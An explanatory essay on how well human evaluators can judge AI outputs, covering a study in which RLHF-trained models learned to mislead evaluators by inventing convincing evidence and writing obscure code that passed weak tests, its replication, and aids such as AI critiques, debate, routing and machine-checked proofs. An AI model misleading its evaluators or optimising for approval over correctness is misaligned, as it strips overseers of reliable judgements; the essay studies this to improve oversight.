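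In one task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and they had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen correctly. In the other task, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

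Wen and colleagues trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model that predicted people's judgements of arguments like these, and once with a reward model that predicted the preferences of ordinary users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that their students wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the official set.

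| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward for these arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. In programming, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount. If correctness stayed exactly the same, nearly all the extra approvals were for incorrect programs.

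The story results can also be used to estimate roughly how informative the judgements were. When half of the outputs are correct, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers equals 1 minus twice the error rate. About half of the answers were correct before and after training with the Chatbot Arena reward, so the gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 4. If the same holds for the other reward model, the gap went from 14 points to minus 17. Evaluators would then have accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, and the developer would have done better to reverse their verdicts.

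The evaluators were still making an effort. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, and between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, individually made more mistakes. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on the few tests they had written, which the wrong programs often passed.

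The time limit matters a lot for anyone applying this to recruitment. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, and a person reading at an ordinary speed would get through about a fifth of that in three minutes. The evaluators could search a story for evidence but didn't have time to read it all. A higher literacy score might have helped them search, but more time would probably have helped more. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment can't show whether stronger readers or programmers would have been harder to mislead.

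### A failed replication

The experiment became standard evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on it and found problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

During training, the software cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. A model that compared the full and shortened stories estimated that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't reward it for doing so, but it could still learn to sound right. In their own runs with the original code, Chandna and colleagues found that the trained model gave the same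 letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model learned so little, but perhaps not why its accuracy fell as the reward rose.

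According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limits were part of the design, because real evaluators also lack the time to read everything. That fairly describes many evaluators, but it is a weaker defence of hiding the story from the model that has to answer the question. The original paper also did not mention either limit.

The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For programming, the critics found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming model.

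The two papers are compatible on the point that matters most here, which is that real people judged the trained models' outputs and accepted more of the wrong ones. The replication does not challenge this result, but it undermines the claim that a normal, well-run training process would have produced such models. The critics accept that optimising for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

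The size of the effect in current training is unknown, and a developer would have to measure it. A known-answer test from last year is weak evidence about human judgements of this year's model, since the new model's wrong outputs may be more convincing.

The developer should take its wrong items from the model's real errors wherever possible. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the errors of the model they had trained themselves. People might likewise find mistakes that a colleague has planted more easily than mistakes the model made by itself.

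### When a reviewer makes the decision worse

An informative judgement can still do harm if people give it too much weight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision, much as an evaluator does when accepting or rejecting an output.

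People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

Two tasks from a single study illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

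| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. The bird-watchers apparently kept their own answer when it was good and took the AI's when it wasn't. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they could have scored 73% by always agreeing with the AI. Their own judgements were slightly better than chance, if half of the reviews were fake, but they overruled the AI more often than that accuracy justified.

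Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the second figure comes from a small and possibly unusual subset. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics.

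Splitting the work between people and AI was associated with better results than having both do the whole task, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the split caused the difference. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did.

Both analyses measure average performance, so neither justifies removing human reviewers everywhere. A developer may care far more about preventing a few dangerous errors than about the average. A reviewer who wrongly overturns four harmless answers but stops one lethal dose has done the job well, even though average performance fell.

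Medicine also offers an encouraging counterexample. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes. A doctor who is less accurate than the model can still contribute if the doctor's opinion is given the right weight, which may not happen when a lone reviewer has a veto.

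The way a developer sets up the review also affects the result. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 Americans check supposed AI readings of carbon dioxide emissions in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right number whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong readings than those who only had to flag it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. An evaluator who can accept an answer with one click, but must write a paragraph to justify rejecting it, has a similar incentive to accept wrong answers.

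Beck and colleagues had also surveyed the participants' attitudes a week earlier, and those attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. A short attitude survey would be easy to add to a screening test, although applicants who knew its purpose could fake their answers.

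### Models on the adult survey

Reviewers tend to help when they are better than the AI, so a developer would like to place models and people on one scale. The OECD tried this with the Survey of Adult Skills by asking computer scientists to judge whether the AI of the day could answer each question. It did not give the test to any model. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports these judgements and compares them with those from an earlier round in 2016.

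The experts thought AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. Their estimate for the hardest questions, at Levels 4 and 5, rose from 20% to 70%. Adults at Level 3 get 67% of the whole literacy test right, and adults at Level 4 get 86%. The OECD concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy.

The experts' numeracy ratings were much less reliable. Their majority view in 2021 was that AI could answer about two-thirds of the questions, but five experts thought it could answer most of them and another five thought it could answer few. Some had imagined a separate program for each type of question, while others had imagined a single system that could handle them all. Taken at face value, the ratings implied that AI had got worse at numeracy since 2016, which the OECD calls implausible.

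The literacy ratings had weaknesses too. The experts were judging what AI could do after up to a year of development costing up to $1 million, and their individual estimates ranged from 46% to 100%. They gave those ratings about a year before ChatGPT appeared and expected AI to answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026.

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 model's results on the survey, so that forecast has not been tested directly, but other evidence leaves little doubt about the general direction. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that its Claude Fable 5 model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. A model capable of that can almost certainly calculate when an electric car pays for itself.

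Even a perfect score would not mean that a model is at "Level 5" in the way a person is. The OECD points out that tests for people rely on test-takers having ordinary human abilities. Counting the objects in a picture tests whether a person can count, but it tests whether a machine can recognise objects as well as count them. A model could also do well on the survey and fail on tasks that differ only slightly from it.

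The survey is therefore still useful for describing people, but it can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another or from the strongest adults. For basic reading and arithmetic, a developer should assume that the model is usually better than the evaluator, and human review did worst under that condition in the 2024 analysis. The developer then has to test whether the evaluator catches the mistakes the model still makes, because skill scores don't measure this.

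### A flaw that expert review missed

Evaluating frontier AI outputs requires specialists, and even specialists can approve flawed work for years. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message comes from its claimed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, where it passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

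In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

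The designers' account is more favourable to the reviewers. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only one modest step was missing. A person reached results similar to the model's later the same week. NIST had not yet approved HAWK, and its competition is meant to expose such flaws.

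Still, anyone who had relied on HAWK's survival in June would have been wrong. The value of survival, like that of any other judgement, depends on how often review passes sound schemes and how often it passes flawed ones. Nobody knows the real rates, but if, for illustration, half of all proposed schemes are sound, and review passes every sound one and a fifth of the flawed ones, then 83% of the survivors are sound. Review does remove many bad schemes, such as SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. HAWK shows that some flawed schemes survive for two years, but one case can't show what share of them do.

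### When the known answers run out

The HAWK attack was easy to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Anthropic's other main result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for protecting stored and transmitted data. That attack is still far too slow to run, so people had to check it by following the argument. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject first, so specialists might have been quicker.

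A known-answer test at that level of difficulty is close to impossible. If each item took two people a month, 150 items would take 25 years of one person's work. By then the models would have changed many times. Half of the items would also have to contain errors that take a month's work to find, and the developer would need a way to check that the people who established the answers hadn't missed the same errors as everyone else.

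More results of this kind are arriving. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reported in December that Claude had found a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two current encryption and signature standards. The standards remain secure against it. Because the attack is far from practical, people can't check it by running it and again have to judge the argument.

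A developer in this position can extrapolate from the levels it can test. If the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks steadily across those levels, the gap has probably closed, or nearly closed, at the next one. This is a guess, since a new kind of output may be easier or harder to judge than the trend suggests. The developer can also record evaluators' verdicts now and score them after an experiment or further proof settles the question. This works only for questions that do get settled, and the answers come too late to protect anyone who has already acted on the output.

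### The end of unaided judgement

Once the two rates have met for some class of outputs, people can no longer tell good from bad in that class by examining the output, but they may still be able to oversee the system by testing what it produces. Anthropic also describes an attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer against a weakened version of another cipher, LEA. A person who can't follow the mathematics can choose a random key, run the attack and see whether it finds the key. The result carries a great deal of information even though the person's opinion of the argument carries none.

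A developer that can't check a model's medical advice can also exercise oversight by keeping the model out of hospitals, while still using it for work that people can judge. It can require the model's mathematics to be written as proofs that a machine can check, or give evaluators tools that help them find errors.

Judgement aided by any such help needs the same test as unaided judgement, using the same known-answer items and measuring how often evaluators accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. A tool that makes evaluators more confident may lead them to accept more of both. Their approvals would then come faster but carry no more information than before, and the evaluators would be in the loop only "ceremonially", as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* puts it.

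## Helping evaluators judge harder work

When too few people can judge an output, a developer can try to make the judgement easier. The heat pump answer has a difficulty of about 350. Suppose another AI model adds a note that the answer ignores the pump's running cost of €720 a year. The evaluator then only has to check the note and redo one division, which is closer to the survey's easier question about electric cars, with a difficulty of 301.

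The table uses the earlier method to estimate the pool for several sizes of aid. The estimates use the bell curve for numeracy and assume that a score 50 points above the difficulty is enough to meet a 95% bar and that the aid helps everyone equally.

| Difficulty | Adults who clear a 67% bar | Adults who clear a 95% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 350 (no aid) | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| 340 | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| 330 | 12.4% | 2.2% |
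| 300 | 26% | 6.7% |

An aid that lowers the difficulty from 350 to 300 therefore makes the pool about four times as large at the 67% bar and about seven times as large at the 95% bar. With the steeper curve, which fits the top of the scale better, the pool becomes about fourteen times as large at the 95% bar.

But 50 points would be a large gain from an aid. For someone who scores 300, it would mean raising the chance of a correct answer from 28% to 67%. Nobody seems to have measured an aid's effect on the survey's scale, so the estimates below use a rough conversion in which each 10 points in this range multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. They apply it to experiments with two possible verdicts, after removing lucky guesses. The estimates show only the rough size of the effects, because the experimental tasks are not survey questions.

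### Critiques written by AI

The note about running costs is a critique. The best-known early test of such critiques is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which OpenAI researchers trained models called CriticGPT to point out problems in code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that evaluators had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks didn't involve code.

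An evaluator with a critique can check one claim about a few lines instead of searching the whole program. They still have to read code well enough to reject a false claim, because the critics sometimes invented bugs. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. They helped by rejecting false claims, but they don't seem to have found many bugs that the critic had missed.

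### Sending people the cases where they help most

If an AI judge is better than people on average, a developer can still look for the outputs on which people are better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Careful raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as a measure of its confidence.

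The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who judged them, recruited through Prolific, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences, 15% of the total, to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The raters had passed a general competence screen but no test of fact-checking.

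The method is limited by how well the AI judge's confidence predicts its mistakes. The published percentages imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes. About 125 of those were on sentences where its confidence was high, so no person would see them.

An AI judge can also hand cases it is unsure about to a stronger model. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which a model imitates several human evaluators by studying examples of their choices. If the imitations disagree, the system passes the case to a stronger model, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the system leaves the case unjudged. The researchers set the confidence thresholds using 500 human comparisons of summaries and aimed for 90% agreement with people. The system reached that target in 91% of trials but left 44% of the summaries unjudged.

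A developer could send the unjudged summaries to people, although Jung and colleagues did not test this. Their guarantee is also about agreement with the human majority, so a judge that reproduces a misconception most people share will meet the target.

Routing matters more when some errors matter more than others. In a real survey, Ye and colleagues' method saved only 4.5% of human answers. In scenarios they built where questions differed in importance, cost and difficulty together, its error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split. The method estimates which questions are hard from the answers already collected, so it needs no separate pilot study.

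### When evaluators rely on the aid

The main objection to such help is that evaluators may stop judging for themselves and adopt the aid's errors. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, different parts of the fact-checker's work. One group saw none of it and judged 69.3% of the 280 hard sentences correctly.

Most kinds of help made no significant difference to raters' overall accuracy. Only a list of search results with quotations from the pages, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised it significantly, to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw this list were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the AI's verdict was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 62%, a difference that could easily be chance.

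Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the AI was right (86%), but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Since their overall accuracy barely changed, they must have been right on fewer than half of the sentences the AI misjudged. A majority vote among such raters would often confirm the AI's mistake. The raters had read several warnings that the information could be misleading.

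By the rough conversion above, the quotations helped as much as lowering the difficulty by about 10 points, which would make the pool of evaluators about 1.4 times as large at a 67% bar. In a further round, the majority vote of raters who saw the quotations was correct on 84.5% of the hard sentences, and the combined system was correct on 91.3%. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may account for some of the gain.

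In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A developer therefore can't test an aid once and assume it will keep working with the same staff.

Aids may also leave people with the errors they are worst at finding. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of the errors where the supposed AI misread a digit, and about 77% of those where it took a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted, even though those rules were on every screen. Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start did not make them noticeably better at catching later errors, so planting a few mistakes may not prevent overreliance.

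### Letting two models argue

In debate, two AI models argue against each other and a person judges. This is meant to prevent overreliance by having each model point out the flaws in the other's arguments, so that the evaluator doesn't have to find them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The models could quote the story, and the judges could see whether a quotation was genuine, so debate gave the judges information they otherwise lacked.

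People usually already have opinions on real questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people with mainstream or sceptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19. Across 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with almost the same gain in both groups. By the rough conversion, this gain equals nearly 20 points of difficulty and would almost double the pool of evaluators at a 67% bar.

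The experiment also included sessions with a single AI adviser that argued for one side. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard the adviser but rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate. A developer who gives evaluators one persuasive assistant may therefore get less accurate judgments than one who gives them no assistance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take specialist knowledge to judge, and controlled for whether they already knew the answers. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Judges who felt very confident afterwards were more often right, which could help a developer decide which verdicts to recheck. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was not statistically significant.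 Weaker AI models did not improve when they acted as judges, so a developer could not replace the people with cheaper models.

Even after the debates, the human judges were right less than 60% of the time, far below a 95% bar. The judges still had to understand the arguments, which is where the layperson in Irving and Askell's informal trial went wrong.

Debate did not help the fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind. One of the ten groups saw a case that the sentence was accurate and a case that it was inaccurate, and performed no better than people without help. The models couldn't reply to each other, which may have weakened the method. Jain and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, whereas their raters could search the web themselves.

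### Splitting the work among specialists

Judging some AI outputs requires knowledge of several fields, which few people have. If one adult in 200 had trained in law, one in 200 had trained in medicine, and the two were statistically independent, one in 40,000 would have trained in both. In a country of 100 million adults, that is 2,500 people, compared with 500,000 in each field.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a way to use the larger groups. For example, an AI model might have to assign an illness to cardiology, oncology, neurology or dermatology. For each case, the developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the illness belongs to their field. A cardiologist who says no rules out one answer without needing to know the right one.

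The rejections can't show whether a particular diagnosis is right, but they can show how often the model is right across a batch. If q is the share of cases in which the model avoided the rejected answer, and K is the number of possible answers, the estimate is

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four answers and q at 90%, the model's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A model with that accuracy is wrong in 30% of cases. Each rejection rules out one of the three wrong answers at random, so when the model is wrong, the rejection matches its answer a third of the time. That happens in 10% of all cases, which leaves q at 90%.

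Rejections contain less information than full answers. To match the precision of one full answer, a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 4 in this example. With 16 possible answers and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71, and the specialists' time might be better spent on other work.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing question sets. On US medical exam questions, estimates from 300 rejections averaged 92.7%, the same as the score from the full answer key. On a set of maths questions, the estimates were about four points too high. The researchers also used rejections to guide an automated search for better AI systems, and the resulting systems outperformed several hand-built designs.

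No specialists took part in these tests, however. The researchers generated every rejection from the known answers, so none were wrong, but real specialists will make mistakes. If each specialist wrongly rejected one in ten of the cases in their field, the estimate in the example would fall from 70% to about 64%. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of answers that match the specialists' fields, and research plans and legal opinions have no such list. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions could fit, such as what caused a software fault, where each team of engineers can rule out its own component.

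### Training the evaluators

Training also enlarges the pool, by raising people's skill instead of lowering the task's difficulty. As raters at Google DeepMind practised, their individual accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By the rough conversion, that equals nearly 20 points, about the same as the gain from the COVID-19 debates. Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because the less able raters may have dropped out and people in the last round completed about half as many judgements per hour as in the first.

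In the video project by Cen and colleagues, an AI model drafted a description of each clip, a trained person critiqued the draft, and the model revised it in response. New recruits typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on the project's exams. Cen and colleagues say this training was the project's largest cost and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

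The work itself took less time than the training. A trained person spent about 15 minutes on each video, so the whole set took about 1,000 hours, or 50 hours each for roughly 20 people. Even at only ten hours a week, recruits would have trained for 65 to 130 hours. Training on this scale is worthwhile only if the developer keeps people long enough to use what they have learned. Base pay was $30 for ten videos, or about $12 an hour at that pace, before bonuses and deductions. That may not keep professional filmmakers for long.

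The trained evaluators produced descriptions of about 400 words in the time untrained crowd workers took to write 110. The project's annotators rated the crowd's descriptions 3.2 out of 5, the AI drafts 3.9 and the corrected drafts 5.0. They were marking their own team's work, so the perfect score is weak evidence of quality, but the ranking is plausible.

A few people without professional experience, including some of the researchers, also reached a professional standard after more than three months of training. They were unusually motivated, but their success suggests that a developer could draw on people outside the profession if it had time to train them.

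### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, an evaluator can sometimes confirm a result without following the argument. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of short conditions. It said that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules.

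Once Lean accepts the proof, people don't have to look for a gap in the reasoning, but they do have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the researchers meant. In ordinary language, the statement is roughly that for every positive number ε, however small, some algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in at most about 2^(εn) steps.

A reader has to check the definitions behind such a statement and make sure nobody has slipped the conclusion in as an assumption. If the definitions allowed a different program for each n, with no limit on its length, a giant table of stored answers would count as an algorithm and the theorem would be trivial. The reader has to understand the definitions and be able to read Lean, but doesn't need to be able to find or follow the proof. Many more people could learn to do this than could referee the original argument. Researchers also posted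 simpler proofs within days, so people could soon study the reasoning as well.

Few other tasks allow this, because someone first has to define a correct output precisely enough for a machine to check. That definition can be wrong even for simple software. If a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

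A program could check the division in the chatbot's heat pump answer, but the division was right and the error was leaving out the running costs. For a program to catch that error, someone would have to specify which costs belong in the calculation, and anyone who could do so could have judged the answer without the program. The boiler question would be harder to check automatically, because lawyers would have to agree on a formal version of the lease, the statute and the way courts interpret them. Checking whether a summary is fair would require a formal definition of a fair summary, which nobody has.

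### The limits of reviewing time

Evaluators with good tools still need time to use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was completing 44 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

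The number of changes at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Based on the figures above, the total number of changes with written comments grew about 1.7 times, not much more than the number of reviewers. The company's capacity for careful review apparently depended on how many people it had, and the extra changes went to AI reviewers or were approved without comment.

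The lost reviews may have been unnecessary. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, these measures would miss flaws that take longer to surface, and they can't show whether anyone still understands the code. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so its output probably grew faster than most companies' would.

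Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

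*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in the projects it studied closed without explicit review. AI-assisted changes from contributors with no established responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI.

Aids that save time can ease this shortage, but they have to save a lot of it. If output triples and the number of evaluators grows by half, each judgement has to take half as long for evaluators to keep up. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for how thoroughly people review the rest, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more.
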